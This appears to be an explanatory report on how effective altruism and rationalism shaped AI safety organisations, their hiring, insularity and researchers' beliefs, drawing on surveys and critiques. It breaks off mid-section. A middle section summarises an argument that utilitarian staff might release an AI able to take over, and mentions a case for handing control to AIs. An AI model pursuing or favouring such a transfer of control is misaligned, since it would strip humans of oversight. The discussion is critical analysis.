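# How effective altruism and rationalism have shaped AI safety organisations and their researchers' conduct

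## The two movements and the organisations they built

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out where money and careers do the most good. The rationalist community grew up around a few blogs. Its members want to reason better, and many have feared from early on that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger everyone. The two groups overlap heavily, and their members founded, funded or staffed many of the organisations that work on AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, especially catastrophic harm. Most of these organisations are small charities and research groups, but one, Anthropic, is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in the world.

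### Origins

Effective altruists often trace their thinking to a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that a stranger ten thousand miles away has as strong a claim on our help as a neighbour's child. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can on that idea. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that achieve the most per pound. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates the movement from that pledge. A careers service, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. The two projects then needed a legal parent organisation that could employ staff, and in December of that year a small group voted to call it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". Some had pushed for "rational altruism" or "strategic altruism", and MacAskill thought "effective altruism"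 was too abstract to catch on.

Earlier starting points are also defensible. *How old is the effective altruism movement?* lists several, including the first blog post from the charity evaluator GiveWell in December 2006 and 2009 discussions on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum. The choice depends on whether one is dating the ideas or the community.

The rationalist movement grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog started in 2006. In February 2009 one of its writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, spun off a forum called LessWrong. Its founding texts are Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, which cover cognitive biases and Bayesian inference, the rule for revising a belief in proportion to new evidence. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten, later brought in a wider readership, as did Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users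 said they had found the site through the fan fiction.

Effective altruists ask what to do with money and working time, while rationalists ask how to reach true beliefs and act well on them. Rationalism doesn't oblige anyone to give money away, and many people belong to only one movement. But effective altruists took much of their language for discussing probability and uncertainty from the rationalists, and the two groups arrived at much the same view of AI.

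### How AI rose up the list

For the rationalists AI was there before the blogs were. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. The worry runs roughly like this. A machine that is good enough at AI research can improve its own design, and the improved machine can do the same again, faster. Nothing in that process guarantees that the result will want what people want. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, supplied the famous illustration in 2003: an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, people included. Many of today's prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with drawing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving,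 itself a large funder of AI safety.)

Effective altruists came to AI through a method for comparing causes. They rate a problem on its importance (how much good would come of solving it), its tractability (what share of it extra resources would solve) and its neglectedness (how little money and work it already gets). Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of the good that one more dollar or worker would do. Longtermism is the view that protecting future people, including those who will live centuries from now, should be a top priority. If those people count as much as people alive today, preventing extinction is enormously important, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. AI also rated highly on neglectedness, since perhaps 400 people worked full-time on its dangers as late as 2022. Its tractability was the least certain of the three, because nobody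 could show in advance that safety research would lower the risk, and any error in that guess changes the final estimate proportionally.

Rao (2026), a blogger with many friends in these circles, makes a broader criticism in *EA Safety*. Rao thinks their members are good at quantifying their doubts within a model but bad at questioning the model itself, including its assumptions about what counts as value or which futures matter. The objection is stronger for AI than for malaria nets, where a trial can at least show whether fewer children died.

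Concern with superhuman intelligence was present early in effective altruism. In January 2003, six years before the Oxford pledge, a contributor named Anand wrote an "EffectiveAltruism" page for the wiki of SL4, a futurist mailing list. Anand compared a $1,000 gift to an AIDS foundation with work on the singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and favoured the singularity. In the usual account, which Scribner (2026) gives in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the movement began with malaria and farm animals and turned to AI later. That seems right as a description of where most members put their effort. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended an EA conference in October 2026, remembered finding the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" before coming round to it.

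AI is now one of effective altruism's top priorities, alongside global health. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey of roughly 1,850 people, who rated AI risk and global health highest, ahead of biosecurity and animal welfare. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has received much more money for many years. Yet effective altruists are a minor presence in global health as a whole, while they dominate AI safety, partly because, as Transformer notes, they entered the field so early.

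### The organisations

| Founded | Organisation | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Berkeley | Long devoted to the mathematics of safe AI; now mainly policy work and public warnings |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | Bostrom's university institute for research on threats to human survival; closed in 2024 |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours | Oxford, later London | Careers advice for people who want to do the most good |
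| 2012 | Center for Applied Rationality | Berkeley | Workshops on reasoning and cognitive bias |
| 2014 | Open Philanthropy, since November 2025 Coefficient Giving | San Francisco | Grants for global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes |
| 2021 | Redwood Research | Berkeley | Research on keeping AI systems under control even if their goals are bad |
| 2021 | Anthropic | San Francisco | Trains and sells the Claude models; also does safety research |
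| 2021 | MATS | Berkeley and London | Pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors |
| 2023 | METR | Berkeley | Tests what the most capable AI models can do and how dangerous that is |

Several of these organisations grew out of one another or out of closely related groups. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught classes in clear thinking, began as a spin-off of MIRI, an institute concerned with the dangers of AI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

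Many effective altruists went to work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic instead of the non-profits. Forlini attributes this to their belief that AI could do humanity enormous good but might also destroy it.

### Offices, houses and forums

Much of this work happens in very few places. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, houses staff from a number of safety groups. The London Initiative for Safe AI plays a similar role in London, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs an office building in Oxford, Trajan House. Many rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area live in group houses, and some have polyamorous relationships with each other. Transformer's reporter thought it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area who had no close friends or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Nobody has counted these ties, but the reporter interviewed people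 across the field.

The rest of the contact happens at conferences and online. EA Global, effective altruism's main conference series, drew 2,943 people in 2025, 28% more than the year before. About 11,400 people logged in to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, though only about 1,800 both read twenty posts and wrote something. LessWrong is the rationalists' equivalent, and many safety researchers discuss their work there or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

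Dense personal ties are a feature of effective altruism's AI safety wing, especially in the Bay Area, but life in a Berkeley group house is not typical of effective altruists in general. In the 2024 survey, 6.7% of respondents lived in London, the largest share of any city, and 5.7% lived in the Bay Area. A majority lived outside the big hubs. A Dutch student who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities may never have met a safety researcher.

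### How many people, and who counts

The most detailed count of the field dates from September 2025. It was made by searching the web for AI safety organisations, looking at each one's website and estimating its staff. The total was about 600 people working full-time on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are rough, with errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 counted. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The count also largely omits Chinese groups and academics who work on safety under another name. More than 1,100 people probably work on AI safety in some form, but how many more depends on what counts as safety work.

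Figures for the size of the movements are even less certain. Giving What We Can had 11,539 members in 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimates that its programmes reached 58,000 people in 2025, but that includes anyone who opened three pages of its website. About 10,000 engaged repeatedly, and the centre classed some 2,700 as making a significant contribution through their work. There is even less data on the rationalists, though 588 people answered LessWrong's own survey in 2023. One attempt to estimate the combined size of the two movements arrived at about 10,000 people and doubled that to be generous.

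Forlini reports that respondents to EA surveys are mostly male, white and left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4. Some of what outsiders attribute to ideology may just be what happens when young people run organisations.

Many AI safety researchers belong to neither movement. The 2025 count includes about 135 people at government bodies in Brussels, London and Washington, as well as university groups, including those at MIT and Peking University. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and presumably many of the newcomers came for the subject rather than the movement. But a person's employer doesn't show whether they have ties to either movement. Christiano, for example, came up through the Bay Area's safety groups before he became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

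There is no obvious test to use instead. Asking people whether they belong doesn't settle the question, because many answer "sort of". When Astral Codex Ten surveyed 5,981 readers in 2024, 716 identified as effective altruists and another 1,908 said "sort of". For LessWrong the figures were 736 and 2,536. Partial members outnumbered full members by about three to one, so any count depends heavily on whether the researcher includes them. People also have reasons to drop the label. The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, was prosecuted. In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". eNCA notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a reputation as a key figure in the movement's early days but now keeps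 his distance from it. According to Scribner, neither he nor Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has ever identified as an effective altruist. Opponents, on the other hand, gain by applying the label as widely as they can. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked groups.

Rao avoids the difficulty by treating both movements, and much of the AI safety world around them, as a single "EA formation". On this view, someone belongs if a recognisable set of ideas has formed their thinking, with no formal membership required. This includes people who dropped the label but kept the beliefs, but it also makes the claim that the movement influences its members true almost by definition. Membership could also be defined by ties such as a grant, a job or a forum account, which are easier to check but include people who took only the money.

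All this makes any claim about the movements' influence hard to test. Suppose safety researchers publish on forums far more often than other computer scientists do. To attribute this to effective altruism, one would want to compare the safety researchers who are members with those who are not, and the result will depend on how membership is defined. Even a clear difference would not show whether the movement changed these people or attracted people who already worked that way.

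## How a shared community could change what researchers do

A community can only affect its members' conduct through specific mechanisms, such as influencing who hires them or whose opinions they trust. Critics of effective altruism have proposed several, all of which are plausible and could operate at once, so it helps to ask what an outsider would observe if each were operating.

### Five mechanisms

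A shared community could change what researchers do through hiring. Effective altruists call a person "value-aligned" if that person shares the movement's outlook (the phrase has nothing to do with aligning AI systems). A team that agrees on its goal spends little time debating it, so a manager picks the value-aligned applicant, who later helps to pick the next one. After a few rounds, nobody on the team finds its assumptions odd, and its mistakes go unnoticed. The manager may still have good reasons for hiring this way. After three people from one forecasting organisation launched a startup, the forum user casebash, in *casebash's Shortform*, urged such organisations to take more care over whom they hire, because people who worry less about AI might use what they learn there to speed up its development. But casebash also granted that a range of viewpoints helps to counter bias. If hiring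 has this effect on teams, organisations that screen for outlook should make mistakes that outsiders spot at once, and should make fewer of them after hiring some outsiders.

A researcher in Berkeley whose employer, housemates, friends and partner all come from one circle could lose a job, a home and a relationship over a single quarrel, so silence looks sensible even if nobody has threatened anything. Dependence on one funder has a similar effect, as Gooen points out in *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*. If a critic upset someone at Coefficient Giving, that person could say nothing and turn down the critic's next application, and the critic would never find out why. It therefore makes sense to be careful even if no such grudge exists, though Gooen thinks assurances from the funder help. If this account is right, people with outside friends or a secure university post would criticise more openly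 than people without them, and members would become more outspoken once they leave.

Deference is harder to see from outside. A newcomer hears the case for AI risk, gets lost halfway through and notices that impressive people accept it. Some of these newcomers "walk away regardless believing the conclusions", according to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*. It is reasonable to move towards the view of someone who knows more, but if a hundred people defer to the same five, a poll will show a hundred people in agreement when only five have worked through the argument. Opinion would then probably shift suddenly after a prominent person changed their mind, and many of those who shifted would probably have trouble explaining why.

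Belief in extreme stakes could change how researchers justify their own conduct. If AI may kill everyone within a few years, breaking a confidence or skipping a consultation looks trivial, and there seems to be no time for proper procedure. Secrecy can look responsible too, since a published result might help a reckless company. But the same belief can support stricter rules. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the worse and less reversible a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be. The belief may also change little. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whose reporting Qureshi summarises, found AI researchers who think their technology might kill everyone and build it anyway. Comparing colleagues within one organisation would help test whether the belief loosens conduct. If it does, those who expect catastrophe soonest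 would be expected to bend the most rules.

Finally, many effective altruists are consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. A strict consequentialist should break a promise whenever breaking it does more good, and may be too quick to conclude that it does. In the movement's surveys between 2014 and 2019, 64% to 81% of respondents favoured consequentialism, compared with 23% in a survey of philosophers. This gap in professed theory would matter for conduct if the consequentialists also broke more promises than their colleagues and defended this by pointing to the good it did.

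### A study of the community's habits

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in *First Monday* in April 2024, is the closest thing to a field study of this subject. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about repeatedly meeting people from these circles at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley, and about starting the study in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to boost them. The study is ethnographic, meaning that it describes a group's everyday practices to explain how the members arrive at what they take to be knowledge.

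Ahmed and colleagues looked at four channels through which the community could influence researchers. Careers advice and web forums bring people in. In the paper's hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the forums. Forecasts estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Research papers turn concern about those dangers into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the sponsors choose.

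The paper's main claim is that these channels reinforce one another. A student can join the community through a forum, publish a first paper there and find the prize that pays for the second. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have in this way become one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas also reach people who never joined. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used grants from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to buy time out of teaching, and thought of them as ordinary grants. A listener at Princeton asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure, like the one for research funded by tobacco companies. Ahmed had seen the opposite, including forum posts that suggested not mentioning a connection to effective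 altruism.

This is much better evidence about how people enter the field than about how they behave once they are in it. The study has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine in depth parallel communities such as AI ethics, whose researchers also have mentors, conferences and favourite funders. It is also uncertain whether there is one community to describe. *What holds AI safety together?*, which maps co-authorship in 200 papers, likens the field to a trading zone between different sectors. The review process was also unusual. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, explained that earlier reviewers had found many of the papers too negative about the community. Review by fellow contributors is awkward for a study of insularity, but it doesn't make the observations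 wrong.

A later critique, *Whose Safety?* (2026), compares 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 with 4,226 papers on AI ethics. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the ethics papers, while only about 1% of the safety papers study people. Training in computer science seems a simpler explanation for this choice of methods than a shared community. Of the safety papers, 97.1% came out at machine-learning and language-processing venues, where most authors measure models against benchmarks whatever they think about human extinction. Catastrophic risk, the movement's distinctive concern, hardly appears in the papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits effective altruism with heavy influence on the field's direction, and that may be right about which problems attract money.

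Research on alignment researchers' daily work would give more direct evidence of their conduct. Ahmed's group was studying these work practices, according to Princeton CITP, the university centre where the group worked.

### Criticism from members

Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had known the effective altruism movement since 2015, objected to value alignment on the movement's own forum in 2020. Cremer noticed that central organisations used the term constantly but had never defined it. It could mean supporting the movement, sharing its worldview or working on the right problems. Cremer accepted that people who agree get things done faster. But effective altruists don't yet know what the greatest good is, so they need colleagues who will notice when they are wrong. Instead, leaders tended to fund and hire people who thought like them. The movement also prized intelligence so highly that junior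 members who were puzzled by a leader's decision couldn't tell whether it was bad or they were too slow to understand it, and asking could make them look slow. Members therefore voiced only small disagreements.

Cremer acknowledged that the evidence was mostly personal experience and that too much disagreement can also cripple a group. One commenter replied that efficiency should count for more than diversity, because effective altruists are an interest group speaking up for future people and don't decide humanity's future. The reply is less convincing now that people from the movement hold senior posts at AI companies.

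In January 2023, two months after FTX went bankrupt, about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous post of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They argued that being "value-aligned" in practice means accepting a set of views and habits, including utilitarianism, longtermism and attaching a probability to every belief. A person could reject nearly all of these and still want to do the most good possible.

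The post also distinguishes shallow criticism, such as "We should rate intervention X 12% higher", from deep criticism, which questions a basic assumption or a powerful person. It says the movement is very good at listening to the first kind, but that critics who offer the second could lose future funding. Its example is *Democratising Risk*, a paper in which Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the movement's approach to existential risk. According to the post, the pair lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper, and senior figures, whom it doesn't name, tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Prominent funders say they value pluralism and want applicants to give their real views. The post accepts that they are sincere, but argues that a promise isn't enough when most grants seem to go to people with orthodox views.

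These claims are hard to assess because they are anonymous. Critics who feared for their careers would likely withhold their names, but that also prevents readers from checking their stories. Silence is ambiguous too, since both frightened and contented members keep quiet. Some support comes from people who had less to hide. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, and the mistakes they saw in their own field included insularity and too little independent thinking. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so they weren't hostile outsiders, but they also can't represent AI researchers in general.

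### Utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, pushes the worry about consequentialism much further in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Total utilitarians want to maximise wellbeing, added up over all sentient beings, and give no species priority.
2. AIs may become sentient. They could then outnumber humans and get far more pleasure out of the same resources.
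3. If so, total wellbeing would be highest if AIs received almost everything, even at humanity's expense.
4. Many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way.
5. When human survival conflicts with the chance of enormous AI wellbeing, some of them may therefore gamble with human survival.

The third step is an old objection to utilitarianism in a new setting. Philosophers have imagined a "utility monster" that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarianism would require everyone else to give it everything. Some utilitarians have considered a compromise, and Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses leaving humans 0.01% of resources.

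The fourth step needs evidence about actual people, and Hendrycks relies mainly on biography. He lists senior staff at Anthropic who married or lived with prominent effective altruists, but these relationships don't reveal anyone's moral theory. The essay also gives an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and because it covers the whole profession, it can't show that effective altruists are more comfortable with extinction than their colleagues.

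Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people named would endorse extinction. The danger he describes would arise if staff had to choose between human control of AI and future happiness. If voters decided to keep humans in control, utilitarian staff who thought this sacrificed too much future happiness might release an AI that could take over. The essay gives no example of anyone at a company doing this, although it shows that some people hold related views. For example, Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who has worked at the think tank Forethought, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs".

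Many effective altruists went into AI safety to prevent extinction, which is an obvious objection to the argument. Hendrycks answers that "existential risk", as Bostrom's institute at Oxford sometimes used the term, covered threats to intelligent life in general, including AIs. A future without humans but full of happy machines would hardly count as an existential catastrophe in that sense. The disagreement is therefore partly about whom these researchers mean to save, and one could ask them. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a member who shared the essay on the movement's forum rejected its conclusions but thought that some effective altruists sometimes reason this way and that the rest should have an answer ready. Supporting the argument as a claim about conduct would require evidence that utilitarian staff resist human control over AI more often than their colleagues do.

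### How the same norms could improve conduct

Defenders can argue that several of these mechanisms also have benefits. People are bad at noticing their own biases, and friends who read their work closely are better at it. For this reason, rationalists increasingly treat the search for truth as a joint project. On this view, close ties make criticism well informed, even though they also make it risky.

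Some of the movements' norms should help keep researchers honest. Researchers who state probabilities in public know they may later be shown to be badly calibrated. GiveWell and 80,000 Hours keep public lists of their own mistakes, which makes later mistakes harder to hide. A consequentialist can also decide to keep promises as a rule, because people who make exceptions in their own favour usually miscalculate and because trust is worth more than most single gains. Yudkowsky's Sequences warn that people shouldn't trust their own arguments for doing wrong in a good cause. Judging acts by their results doesn't automatically lead people to break promises, though nobody has shown that members keep promises better or worse than other people.

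Evidence on candour is limited. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, but none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. Researchers may therefore admit doubts without having let anyone else check their work. The sample is tiny, though, one person did all the coding, and there were no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison. *Doing EA Better* argues that numbers can mislead in a similar way, because a probability that began as a hunch looks like a measurement once it is in a spreadsheet, and people with enough freedom over such numbers can justify almost anything.

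Prizes for criticism are the most unusual of these norms. Effective altruist groups have twice offered five-figure sums for the best criticism of their own work. It's unclear whether the prizes changed anything. In one contest, a pseudonymous entry that won nothing warned that effective altruists had a blind spot about conflicts of interest and ran political and ethical risks by taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. A related comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried got so many downvotes that its author eventually deleted it.

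Critics chose this example with hindsight, and the judges can't have known which warning would come true. But the case shows that a contest can fail when judges and voters assess the entries, even after the offer of money has brought out the right warning from someone afraid to sign it. Winning might not have helped either, since a prize pays the critic but doesn't oblige anyone else to act. *Doing EA Better* praises one reform at the forum, separate scores for a comment's popularity and for agreement with it, but doesn't attribute it to a contest. So far the prizes have produced criticism, but there is little sign that they have produced changes. A fair test would list the changes proposed to organisations in every entry, winning or losing, and check a year later what each organisation had done.

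### Rival explanations

Most of the conduct that critics blame on effective altruism or rationalism also has more ordinary explanations.

| Explanation | How it could lead to bad conduct | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up culture | Founders hire friends, work fast and put off writing rules | The same problems at start-ups with no ties to either movement |
| Commercial pressure | Investors and competitors reward speed and secrecy | More problems at companies than at charities, especially before a launch or funding round |
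| Youth | Managers have never dealt with a complaint or a conflict of interest | Fewer problems under experienced managers with the same beliefs |
| Small size | In a staff of ten, whoever hears a complaint probably knows its target well | The same problems at small charities in other fields, and fewer as an organisation grows |
| Individual character | A dishonest or domineering person behaves badly anywhere | Problems that follow one person from job to job |

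Commercial pressure is the hardest to separate from belief, because at an AI company both are reasons to move fast and keep secrets. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications affected which projects people took on, but a firm with no ideology might review publications in the same way. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles before turning against them, told Hendrix that profit is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres argues that the companies' founders took the idea of superintelligence from movements such as transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. That may explain why the companies exist, but it explains less about how their staff behave now. Torres adds that many employees don't share the vision or don't know about it.

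Asking people for their reasons doesn't settle whether their community influenced them, because someone with both a noble and a commercial motive will probably mention the noble one. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport says OpenAI acted negligently in a test of its models' hacking ability, and suspects that the people responsible excused this as a step towards superintelligence. But Newport also notes that the company wanted to go public and may have needed a good score.

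Comparisons between whole organisations are hard to interpret because most AI safety charities are young, small and full of effective altruists, and any of these traits could explain why they differ from, say, a government laboratory. Following the same people while one thing changes would be more informative. Suppose a researcher leaves a Berkeley group house for a university post elsewhere, still expects AI to be catastrophic and starts criticising former colleagues by name. Dependence on the community would then explain the researcher's earlier silence better than belief would. If a charity adds outsiders to its board, keeps its staff and starts handling complaints properly, the lack of oversight was probably the problem.

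Individual character needs a different test, because a dishonest person can turn up in any field, but a community can change how long that person stays in the field. The test would compare the time between the first complaint and the first consequence in effective altruist and rationalist circles with the time in other small professions where everyone knows everyone.

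## What safety researchers believe and what they think their colleagues believe

If people in a group keep quiet when they disagree, the others get a false idea of what the group's members think. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), ran two surveys that could detect this, one of about 125 alignment researchers and one of about 250 effective altruists.

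### Their own views and their guesses

Respondents first rated their own agreement with statements, such as that effective altruism is a force for good, on a five-point scale. Later they guessed how the community as a whole would answer. Asking both questions can reveal what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others believe. For example, everyone might privately rate a cause 3 out of 5 but assume that everyone else would rate it 5. A poll that asked only for people's own views would miss this mistake. The method does not require knowing who is right about AI, because it compares the group's guesses only with the group's own answers.

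The table shows the main gaps that AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports between what respondents believe and what they think their colleagues believe. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

| Question | Who answered | Own view | Guess at the community's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How promising is work on AI risk? | Effective altruists | 3.84 out of 5 | 4.43 out of 5 |
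| Should longtermist causes be the movement's main focus? | Effective altruists | About 25% agreed | Over 40% would agree |
| Will AGI arrive within five years? | Alignment researchers | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Are alignment research and making AI more capable incompatible? | Alignment researchers | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| How much does high intelligence matter? | Both, with the larger gap among effective altruists | Less than people supposed | About 2.5 times too high among effective altruists |

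Respondents also underestimated how much their colleagues valued hard work, collaboration and people skills. The intelligence result is relevant to Cremer's complaint that junior members stayed silent for fear of looking slow. If both are right, some junior members feared falling short of a standard that few of their colleagues held.

Researchers were much better at guessing which kinds of research their colleagues favoured. They correctly expected evaluations, which test what models can do, and interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, to be more popular than theoretical work. Perhaps this is because researchers can see what their colleagues work on but not their private doubts about when AGI will arrive. AE Studio noticed that the best-funded causes matched the effective altruists' guesses more closely than their actual views, so respondents may have mistaken the funders' priorities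 for everyone's.

In free-text answers, some researchers also described the field as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers. It is unclear how many said this, because AE Studio used a language model to summarise the answers.

The researchers were alike in some respects. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, compared with about two to one among the effective altruists. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, and the two samples together contained six conservatives. Such ratios are common in engineering, and the sex ratio may be changing. MATS, the mentoring programme, replied that its mentors in the winter of 2023–24 included twelve men for every woman, but that the ratio among applicants for the following summer was 2.6 to one.

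### Did AE Studio ask the right people?

AE Studio recruited nearly everyone by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised $40 to charity for each eligible response. One reader gave up partway through the questionnaire and suspected that busy, senior people had done the same. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and that 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. But the donations may have drawn in particular groups. The researchers' most popular choice of charity was AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time, and one respondent admitted taking part largely to help it. The mix of respondents affected at least one result, since about 75% of those who had never published an alignment paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with 55% of those who had.

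The result on AI risk has a more serious problem. David Moss, who works on the movement's own, much larger surveys, objected that in those surveys the most engaged effective altruists give AI a higher priority, while the less engaged prefer causes such as global poverty. Cameron Berg of AE Studio replied that its sample was already an engaged group, because it consisted of people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Moss then produced results for more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, and they too put AI risk and biosecurity first.

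AE Studio had also asked a different question from the larger surveys. It asked how promising a cause was, so a respondent could call every cause very promising, while the larger surveys asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. Moss thought that "promising" might also suggest something new and undeveloped. Berg accepted that the larger surveys were a better guide to action, and AE Studio changed its heading on the forum from "lukewarm views about longtermism" to a statement that effective altruists are not collectively aligned about it.

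Later evidence favours Moss. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, 35% of respondents rated AI risk a top priority, more than for any other cause. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% for less engaged respondents.

AE Studio's respondents were guessing the views of the community, not of the 250 people who filled in the form. If the community is keener on AI than the sample was, their guess of 4.43 may have been roughly right, and the apparent misjudgement would come from an unusual sample. The gaps on AGI and intelligence are not directly contradicted by a larger survey, as this one is, but they depend on the same kind of recruitment.

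### The 2026 summit and the echo chamber

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees for forecasts, and 59 agreed in February to let them publish the answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

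Estimates of the risk varied widely around these medians, from 5% to 95%, and respondents didn't all have the same disaster in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might leave the future quite good. Another wouldn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence.

Respondents agreed more about where effort should go. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on the danger that people would use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents slightly favoured putting less effort into the older worry that AI itself would take over.

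One commenter called this an echo chamber. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the people most central to those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders and key thinkers believe. Several widely read memos had urged more work on AI-assisted seizures of power, which was also the poll's clearest recommendation. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

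An organiser conceded that the event selected people who worried about existential risk, that the agenda featured talks on seizures of power, and that some attendees answered after reading the memos. But the organiser thought many had answered before reading them and had long held views on these questions. The organisers recommended certain memos only at first, and after that attendees' votes decided which ones were prominent.

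Another commenter was more concerned about who had been left out, and listed five groups that think about AI risk differently:

- people around MIRI
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study the social and political side of safety
- people around Anthropic

An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. The commenter proposed a stricter test of whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

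The echo-chamber objection is convincing for the question about resources, where the answers agreed with the memos. It is less convincing for the forecasts, because the estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers could check how much the memos mattered by comparing answers given before and after they circulated. That wouldn't remove the effect of the guest list, which may be large. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, half of the answers about when machines could do all human work fell between about 2045 and some date after 2120. The questions differed and AI advanced quickly between the two surveys, so the guest list can't account for the whole difference.

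### Why AI experts disagree

Both polls mostly reached people inside the movements. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded.

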